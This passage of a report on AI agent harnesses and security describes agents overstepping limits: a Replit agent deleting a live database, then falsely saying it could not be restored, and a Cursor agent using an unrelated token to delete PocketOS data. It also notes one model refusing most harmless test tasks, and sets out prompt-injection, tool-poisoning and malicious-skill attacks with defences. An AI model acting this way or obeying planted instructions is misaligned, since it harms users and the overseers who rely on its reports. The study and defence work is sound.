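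The best comparison of competent harnesses comes from Yao and colleagues, who tested seven with ten models on 274 text-based tasks. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. Nanobot was often the worst, and without it the gaps for the three GPT-5.6 models were only about 3 points. Models with higher average scores also varied less between harnesses, which fits the idea that a harness mostly makes up for what the model can't do by itself.

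The gap between harnesses was wider when only complete work counted. GLM-5.3 earned full marks on 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex, but its average scores were close, at 70.3 and 68.6. A harness can therefore affect whether an agent finishes the last part of a job even when it has little effect on the rest.

Harnesses also affect how an agent fails. In Vats and Golev's tests, runs in Goose usually ended without a finished answer, OpenHands was the only harness whose agents submitted solutions that failed checking, and OpenCode's agents more often ran out of time. The pattern was broadly the same for both models. Even at the same pass rate, a reviewer may prefer an agent that reports that it failed to one that submits a plausible wrong answer.

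Code mode and expert-written skills have each raised success rates by more than 10 points in tests with an unchanged model, because they gave the model a new way to act or knowledge it lacked. Most finished harnesses, by contrast, offer broadly the same tools, a shell and ways to read and edit files.

### Why rankings depend on the pairing

An average across models can hide large effects for one of them. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose. Goose offers a shell and a tool for viewing images. Qwen kept calling a tool named `read` or `read_file`, which Goose doesn't have, while other models used the shell to read the same files. Across 261 inspected runs in each harness, Qwen called missing tools 69 times in Goose and never in OpenCode, which does offer a reading tool. In some tasks Qwen got past this error and made the right decisions, but then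 kept reconsidering them and never wrote the files.

The harness can also change which of two strong models scores higher. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 in several harnesses. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in each harness.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DSH | 22 | 33 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 |
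| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

Each agent had one counted attempt per task, so Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could be chance. GPT's lead of 19 tasks in Pi is far too large for that. GPT-6 Astra would look twice as good as Claude if they were tested only in Pi, but about equal if they were tested only in OpenHands.

Part of the explanation is how each model tends to use tools. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in Pi, so Pi's lack of a default limit seldom hurts it. Kimi K3 often sends malformed tool calls, and it did best in openJiuwen on all three of the study's benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Li and colleagues had to assemble the openJiuwen agent from a software kit, and on two benchmarks they added a message before each model call with the time remaining, which may account for some of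 openJiuwen's advantage.

A model's own developer doesn't always provide its best harness. Claude Code was the best for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex wasn't the best for GPT on any of them. The most expensive combination wasn't the best either. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% in Pi at $4.66 per task and 52% in DSH at $19.94 per task.

Choosing a harness for each model helps modestly. Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using one harness for all the models, this raised the share of tasks with full marks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and barely changed the average score. A developer with a few dozen representative jobs could run the same test, but would need to repeat it after changing the model.

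### Fewer bad runs

A harness can make an agent more consistent without improving its best work. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 long research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a machine-learning model, with 2 to 12 hours for each. Each agent attempted each task three times, and a program scored the results from 0 to 1.

The comparison covered Claude Code, OpenCode and each developer's own harness. Each model's best score in three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, but average scores changed more. Kimi-K2.7-Code's average was 0.055 higher in its developer's harness than in Claude Code, and 0.046 higher in OpenCode. GPT-5.5's average rose by 0.019 and 0.014 respectively. The three models ranked in the same order in every harness.

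This difference matters little to a person who can run a job three times and keep the best result. But the studio's agent gets one chance to send each reminder, so its average run matters more than its best.

### Harnesses that tune themselves

Developers usually improve a harness by reading records of failed runs and changing whatever seems to have caused the failures. Lin and colleagues automated this work with three agents that all used GPT-5.4. One attempted the tasks. Another read the records of those attempts and reported why each had succeeded or failed. A third edited the harness, including its tools, instructions, long-term memory and the code that runs between steps. It had to name the tasks it expected each edit to fix and those the edit might break. The next round tested these predictions, and the system reversed edits that hadn't worked. The editing agent couldn't change the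 grader or switch models, which blocked the easiest ways to cheat.

Ten rounds of changes to the harness took about 32 hours and raised the pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues also added each changed part to the original harness by itself. Long-term memory raised the score to 75.3%, new tools to 73.0%, and the code that runs between steps to 71.9%, but the new instructions lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains sum to 11.1 points, but the full system gained only 7.3, partly because several parts made the agent repeat the same final checks.

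The editing agent was much better at predicting which tasks its edits would fix than which they would break. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix did improve, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke.

The 77.0% is also the best score from ten rounds on the same 89 tasks that guided the edits, so part of the gain may come from fitting those tasks. Lin and colleagues gained 5.1 to 10.1 points when they moved the finished harness to three other model families, but they tested it on the same tasks. On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that were not used in the tuning, the tuned harness passed 75.6% and the original passed 75.2%, though the tuned harness used 12% fewer tokens.

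Wang and colleagues tested this concern. They tuned harnesses on 45 tasks from a corrected version of the benchmark, picked the one that did best on 10 more, and measured it on the remaining 34. Across three models, the average score was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Their search ran for only five rounds with one attempt per task and left out a component that borrowed ideas from public coding agents, so it was weaker than the original.

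Without access to the grading tests, having the model make five separate attempts and choose one raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while five rounds of harness tuning with the same computation gave 67.4%. For a single important job on a familiar type of task, running the agent several times seems a better use of money than tuning its harness.

How well a tuned harness transfers depends on how closely the new tasks resemble the ones it was tuned on. *Beyond Final Scores* reports a smaller trial in which Claude Opus 4.8 tuned Claude Code for another model over four rounds, using three tasks about making software run faster. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 with the same harness, and there was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. The changes were simple, requiring the agent to work out what the scoring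 program rewards, try a larger change when progress stalled, and restore its best version before finishing.

Tuning helped most when the agent could change its harness while working on an unfamiliar problem. Wang and colleagues tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which the player must discover the rules by acting. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own memory, skills and tools as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. Memory alone raised the scores to 59.3 and 25.9. The agents also wrote tools, such as one that compares successive screens to show what a move changed.

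These games leave plenty of room to improve, can't be solved from habits learned in training, and give feedback after every move. Each agent tuned for one game at a time, so the gains don't show that its tools would help in another.

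## Hostile instructions and dangerous combinations of tools

Every tool that brings text into an agent's context lets the writers of that text try to influence the agent. The studio's agent is open to prompt injection through customers' payment references and emails. The damage depends on the agent's other tools, because an instruction to forward the client list has no effect on an agent that can't send anything.

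### Why models follow instructions in the text they read

The studio's general instructions, the owner's request, the tool definitions and a customer's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies this as the cause of prompt injection. He coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input never runs as a command, but a language model has no separate input for data.

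A harness can put markers around an email to label it as outside material, and developers train models to give such text less authority. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions planted in the email, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them. The markers are tokens like the rest of the input, and the model's response to them is learned, so it may still follow a planted instruction if an attacker finds an unfamiliar wording.

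Even perfect labels would leave a problem, because users often want the agent to act on what it reads. If the owner says "deal with whatever clients have asked for in today's email", a client's request to resend an invoice is a legitimate instruction that arrives as data. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such open requests on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily fooled model, carried out the attacker's action in 87.5% of cases when the user had left the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more specific requests.

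### Three useful abilities that together allow theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to outside content and a way to send information out. Each is useful on its own. If an agent has all three, anyone who can add text to the content it reads can try to make it send them the private data.

A single tool can supply more than one of these abilities. The studio's mailbox search returns private data and strangers' text together. GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three, since it could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests that others can see. A tool that a developer might class as read-only, such as a page reader, can also send information out. When a tool loads a web page or an image, the site's server receives the address, which can contain stolen data.

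The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so the 58-tool library described earlier has 1,653 pairs and 30,856 triples. Doubling it to 116 tools gives 6,670 pairs and 253,460 triples, about eight times as many. Adding one tool to the original 58 creates 58 new pairs and 1,653 new triples, and reviewing that tool by itself covers none of them.

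Most combinations of tools are harmless, and developers don't have to inspect each one. They can check whether each tool returns private data, whether it returns outside content, and whether it can send anything out. Any set of tools that together does all three is dangerous. For 58 tools, this takes 174 checks.

The studio's agent has five tools, which makes ten possible sets of three. If the studio writes its own invoices and customer records, only the payments and mailbox tools return outside text, and five of the ten sets combine all three abilities. All five include the tool that sends email, so replacing it with the drafts-only tool suggested earlier would leave no set with all three.

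The trifecta describes theft, but an attacker can also do harm without taking anything. In one test from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent checks a mailbox for urgent messages. A planted marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complies, the user misses the deadline even though no data has left the mailbox.

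### Web pages and emails

With web pages and emails, the attacker controls text the agent will read, such as a review, a message or a comment in a code file. The attack takes effect when the agent reads the text and usually ends with the session. The attacker seldom knows what the user has asked for or which tools the agent has.

Dziemian and colleagues' results come from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with government institutes and AI developers. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% against agents that control a screen, and 2.5% against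 coding agents.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as upper bounds, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But the rates are per attempt, and an attacker can send many emails. At a 0.5% success rate, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone may notice them, so the true chance could be much lower. Still, successes in the competition rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

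The organisers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and replayed them on the other models. The attacks succeeded 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the least resistant models rarely worked on the most resistant ones.

Willison reports that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated how an attacker could steal data through Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Hidden text in a web page that looked like an integration guide led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and use its browser to send them to a site the attacker controlled. Reading a guide, opening a project's files and using a browser are all ordinary steps in programming work.

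### Tool descriptions

An attacker who runs an MCP server controls the descriptions of its tools. A poisoned description takes effect as soon as the harness loads it, even if the model never calls the tool, and the harness loads it again in every session while the server stays connected. The server's operator can also change the description after the user has approved the connection.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool poisoning with 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers. Each of its 1,348 cases added one poisoned tool to a server's normal set and gave the model a harmless request. An attack counted as successful if the model used one of the legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted. Such attacks are hard to detect because the logs show only calls to trusted tools.

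The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time with o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. No model refused more than 3% of them. More capable models were often easier to fool, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models being better at following instructions. In the competition, however, capability had only a weak and statistically insignificant link with resistance to attacks through web pages and emails. All the models in the MCPTox test are old by now, so its rates are a poor guide to current models.

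When Wang and colleagues copied attacks designed for tool results into tool descriptions, almost none worked. A model that resists attacks through one channel may therefore still be vulnerable through the other, so developers need to test both.

A poisoned description can also fool the part of the harness that selects tools. Rai tested this on routers like those in the code-mode study by adding one tool whose description told the router to choose it for every task. A router that was just a prompted language model selected the tool in all 39 tasks. Two milder wordings never worked. Another router, trained to judge each tool separately, selected the poisoned tool in 62% of tasks.

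The test involved only one poisoned tool, but it weakens the case for using routers as a safety measure. A short list can keep the tools an attacker needs away from the agent, as it did in Rai's earlier pilot, but not if the attacker can influence the list. Rai advises against treating a router's choice as permission to use a tool.

### Skills from strangers

Someone who publishes a malicious skill controls a folder of instructions and scripts. The skill's description enters the context in every session, its instructions take effect when the agent loads them, and its scripts run with the agent's access. The model has good reason to follow the instructions because the user installed the skill for that purpose. The skill stays until someone removes it, and any program it has installed may remain even then.

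Criminals have used this channel on a large scale. In late January 2026, Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and on 1 February it disclosed a campaign of malicious skills known as ClawHavoc. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 of the campaign's skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). One account had published 677. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings of their own skills. The skills installed software that stole API keys, saved browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs and Windows computers. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

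*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% appeared to offer a useful task but first told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Software package registries have seen similar tricks for years. The trick is easier to carry out when an agent has a shell, because the agent may install the software without the user checking it. A few skills used a method more specific to agents, rewriting the description of the agent's identity and goals.

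Malicious skills seem to be a small share of the total. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed harmful behaviour in 157, about 0.16%. The true share may be higher, since the count includes only confirmed cases. One actor was behind 54.1% of the activity. The platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

*Skill-Inject*, a benchmark from 2026, measures how agents respond when an otherwise useful skill contains a harmful step, such as deleting files or uploading keys. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) notes that in 39 of 139 cases, a successful attack can destroy the files that would show whether the agent had also done the user's task. Nobody can fully measure how much useful work a defence preserves in those cases.

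Screening out malicious authors isn't enough, because a well-meant skill can still be risky if it gives the agent broad access. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) distinguishes risky skills from malicious ones and cites a study of 473 popular skills, most of which could lead to a malicious action under some configuration.

### Stored memories

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without access to the memory store, by writing something in an email or on a web page that the agent's memory system then saves. The record takes effect when a later session retrieves it, perhaps weeks afterwards, and it can do so again until someone deletes it. For example, if a client falsely claims that the owner has waived late fees, the agent may save this as a fact. In a later session, the agent sees only its own note, with no sign that the claim came from someone who owes money.

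In the memory-echo experiment described earlier, reworded copies of an outdated fact sometimes outweighed a verified correction, which suggests that false records can strongly influence answers. The experiment had no attacker and the old facts contained no instructions, so it does not measure how often an attack would succeed. But an attacker could create the same imbalance by repeating a claim in several emails. Labelling each record with its original source reduced the echo in that experiment, and it would also help an owner find and delete everything that came from one sender.

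### Training models to resist

Well-known attacks succeed far less often against newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

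A model that follows few attacks isn't always resistant to them. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite followed only 2.1% of the attacks, but it completed just 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to do what the attacker asked. GPT-5.5's perfect score covers only the fixed attacks in this benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading it as immunity.

Training a model to resist hostile instructions can also make it refuse harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the environment with attacks, because AgentDojo is designed to test how models handle them. If so, it would refuse much less often in ordinary work.

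Attacks adapted to a particular defence succeed much more often than fixed attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including several that train the model on examples of attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. By adapting their attacks to each one, Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so this is a worst case, and few people writing to a design studio would put in that much effort.

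AI developers now use adaptive attackers in their own tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Shade, an attacker from Gray Swan that writes new injections for 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. The model under test continues each session from the point where it reads the injection. Shade was developed against Claude models, so another company's model may score well partly because the attacks are less effective against it.

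### Filters that look for attacks

A filter checks outside text before the model reads it, and blocks or removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. Willison distrusts products that advertise a 95% detection rate, because he considers that rate a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

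Ma and colleagues tested filters and other defences against a language model that writes injections. The model is told only whether each injection succeeded, then revises the wording and tries again, for six rounds. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier that detects injected text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
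| ProtectAI | Classifier that detects injected text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model that removes instructions from data | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on tool calls, plus a model that checks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so even the weaker filters helped. However, the target model, Claude Haiku 4.5, followed the fixed attack only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter would look excellent against that attack.

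PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the share of ordinary tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text the agents needed. Both filters protected least when the user had not specified the action. PIGuard let through 54.2% of adaptive attacks on those tasks, compared with 17.3% on fully specified ones. A filter that looks for suspicious commands cannot detect a planted request presented as ordinary content, such as an item on a to-do list.

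Limiting what the agent can do worked better. Progent restricts tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace the value back to the user. Both kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of task and lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT was similarly secure but lowered task completion by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

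### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it.

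For an email assistant, Meta suggests accepting messages only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from the agent, or requiring a person to approve each message to an unknown recipient. An agent's abilities can also change during a session. It might browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal records. The planted text may still be in its context, but the agent can't send the records out.

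The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the wording. However, an agent that follows it must give up some functions or ask for approval, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it. Meta doesn't report how the rule affects task completion.

An agent with only two of the three properties can still cause harm. For example, an agent that reads outside text and posts to the studio's public website could publish an attacker's false announcement without access to private data. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

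Memory also creates a gap, because the rule applies to one session at a time. For example, one session might read web pages and save notes, while another can access the accounts and send email. Each session has only two of the properties if the owner counts the notes as trusted, but an instruction planted in a web page can reach the second session through the notes. To apply the rule properly, the owner has to count shared memory as untrusted input whenever any session that writes to it reads outside text. Skills and tool descriptions from strangers also have to count as untrusted input.

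### Plans made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two models. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a program for the whole job. A second model reads outside text and extracts information from it, but it has no tools. If the owner asks the agent to send Maria the invoice she mentions in her latest email, the program might look like this in simplified form:

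```python
mail = latest_email(sender="Maria")
number = reader("Which invoice does this mention?", mail)
invoice = get_invoice(number)
send_email(to=get_customer("Maria")["email"], body=invoice)
```

The planning model never receives the email. If the email contains an instruction to send out the client list, that instruction may affect the reading model's output, but the reading model can only return a value for `number`. The program still sends one message, to the address in the studio's records.

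An attacker could still make the reading model return the number of another client's invoice. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before every tool call. A policy that allows an invoice to be sent only to the client it names would block the message.

This design held up better than any other that Ma and colleagues tested, and rewording an attack doesn't get past it if the policies are right. But it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of their five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 points on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The average was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies about 27 for the other three.

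Most of the failures came from fixing the plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when it learns something new, while CaMeL's program can only follow paths that the planning model anticipated. CaMeL is poorly suited to a request to deal with whatever clients have asked for, because the right actions depend on emails the planning model can't read. Ordinary agents are also most exposed to attack on these open requests. As in code mode, the planning model also needs to know in advance what each tool returns, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description.

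Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out other limits. Someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of them. Information can also escape through the pattern of a program's actions. If a program loads a web page once for every overdue invoice, the site's owner can learn how many invoices are overdue by counting the visits.

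CaMeL also treats the user's request and the tool descriptions as trusted. If the user pastes a suspicious email into the request, the planning model treats it as the user's words. A poisoned tool description also reaches the planning model directly, so CaMeL offers little protection against the attacks Wang and colleagues tested.

An agent can mistake untrusted text for trusted text when another agent passes it on. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary, which carried the instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

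Such cases were rare in the larger test. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and all the remaining successful attacks used text that one agent had passed to another as part of a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made agents pass outside data separately from their requests, so the receiving agent's planning model never saw it. No attacks succeeded after that. The change lowered the task completion rate on the maintenance benchmark by a further 3.2 points, or by less than one point for the two strongest models.

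## Permissions, approvals and limits on damage

An agent can do serious damage with no attacker involved. It may misread a request, or go further than the user wanted in fixing a problem, and act on that mistake with whatever access it has.

### Deletions that nobody asked for

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr's account, he had ordered a freeze on code changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles. It then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

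The agent could reach the live records because the app used one database for both testing and real data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. A separate test database would have protected those records from the deletion. Within days, Replit announced that it would create a test database for every app and restrict the agent to it by default.

In April 2026 an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it found an access token for the cloud provider Railway in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which also held the latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, had written safety rules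 into the project's settings. The agent later listed the rules it had broken, but an explanation written after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

Railway recovered the data. Its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), identifies two weaknesses. First, the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project, but the process for creating a token didn't make the difference obvious. Second, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

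Two other companies blamed people for damage that reports attributed to an agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused an outage in December 2025 by deleting and recreating an environment. Amazon says the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and has made peer review mandatory for production access. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor" after an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a competition show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says the backup had also failed, so the makers had to edit the season again from raw footage. Neither explanation rules out a mistake by the agent, because an agent can misuse excessive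 access that a person granted.

### Why least privilege is hard for agents

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its current task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the call contains, how much data comes back, and how much access a second agent gets when the first delegates work to it. For example, a studio that hid its refund tool from the agent but returned every client's bank details with each payment lookup would be limiting which tools the agent sees but not how much data comes back.

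Permissions are hard to set mainly because nobody knows which access a task needs until the agent has started it. If the studio's owner writes "sort out Maria's double payment", the job may need a refund, a credit note or just a reply. With read-only access the agent must stop and ask, while with full access it can issue refunds in every session, even those unrelated to payments. *PRISM* (2026) describes the usual choice, in which the harness authorises every connected tool once for the whole session.

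People grant too much access even when no agents are involved. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Much of this excess access does no harm because its holders never use it, but an agent looking for a way around an error, as at PocketOS, is more likely to use it.

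Some tasks don't have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's email, files and calendars. About 30–33% of the tasks can be done with any of several sets of permissions. Each set would be insufficient if any permission were removed, yet each authorises operations that the others don't. For Google's services the share is 3.2%. When this happens, someone has to decide which unneeded access is least worrying, and official labels may not help. Microsoft's scale assigns the same level to a grant that reaches 355 operations and one that reaches 11.

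Agents can also use more privilege than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that this happens more often after a tool temporarily fails, and that prompt instructions then help only a little. Training models to prefer the weaker tool helped much more. *OverAct* (2026) compares the tools that agents call with the minimum a request requires, over more than 90,000 runs with seven models. It found that agents' unnecessary access to private data was widespread and increased as requests became vaguer.

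*PRISM* tries to predict the access a task will need. It learns a set of roles from records of earlier tasks, and a router then assigns each new task a role from its description alone. The roles carried 78.3% fewer privileges than full authorisation, and the measured damage an agent could do fell to 15.9% of its original level. Agents completed 78.2% of the tasks, and some of the failures would probably have occurred with full access too. Because the role is assigned before work begins, an agent can lack a tool it needs if the task turns out differently from its description.

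### Lists, credentials and rules for one refund

Suppose the studio connects its payment service, which gives the agent a tool called `issue_refund` that takes an invoice number and an amount. Maria emails to say that she paid invoice 1043 twice and would like $400 back. The payment records show two $400 payments marked 1043, but the second was for invoice 1044, also for $400, and Maria typed the wrong reference. The agent could easily issue the refund by mistake.

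The simplest control is a list of allowed and forbidden calls. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the harness checks each proposed call against the forbidden list, then the allowed list, and refers everything else to a person. If `issue_refund` is forbidden, the agent can't make any refund, correct or mistaken. If it is allowed, every refund goes through, including mistaken ones, because the list doesn't take into account why the agent is using the tool.

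Lists also work badly for general tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. The rule allowed any command for 5% of users and any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, for 43%. Under either kind of rule, the agent could write a script that contacts the payment service directly, without any call to `issue_refund` passing through the harness.

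A limited credential would still restrict that script, because the payment service checks it on every request. The studio could issue one that allows refunds but not changes to bank details, and that expires after an hour. Railway's MCP server similarly uses short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects. The mistaken refund would still go through, since the credential allows refunds. The agent could also bypass the limits if it found a stronger credential elsewhere, as happened at PocketOS.

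Rules on arguments check the values in a call just before it runs. The studio could cap a refund at the amount of the invoice, send it only to the card used for payment, and allow one refund per invoice. This would stop a $4,000 refund typed in place of $400, and a second refund after a restart. Rules in *AgentCap* (2026) can also require the agent to look something up before it writes anything, forbid it to hold two dangerous permissions at once, and track whether a value came from an untrusted source. A rule might therefore refuse an amount that appears only in Maria's email.

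Maria's refund passes all these rules. The amount is right, the card is hers, and the agent looked up the payments first. But the agent drew the wrong conclusion from those payments, and a rule would catch that only if its writer had anticipated clients mixing up two invoices. Someone also has to write and update the rules for every tool, a problem Tallam and Miller raised about CaMeL's policies.

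### What people notice when they approve

An owner who has to approve the refund might know about invoice 1044, but a prompt that shows only "refund $400 on invoice 1043" gives them no reason to think of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. For the refund, it could show that the studio would have one payment left from Maria against two invoices.

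Many approval prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a prompt that didn't reveal the effect. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

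Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, a much higher rate than for permission prompts, which is more telling. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

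The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it sells. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an independent experiment, found more vigilance, but not enough to rely on. Participants who reviewed each action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Each person saw only seven such actions, so fatigue probably played a smaller part.

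In the study's first random sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission policy in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It makes sense that they blocked less, because people writing a policy have to foresee what the agent will try.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A harness that widened an agent's permissions after every tenth approval could therefore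 give the agent more access because its user had stopped paying attention.

### Automated reviewers

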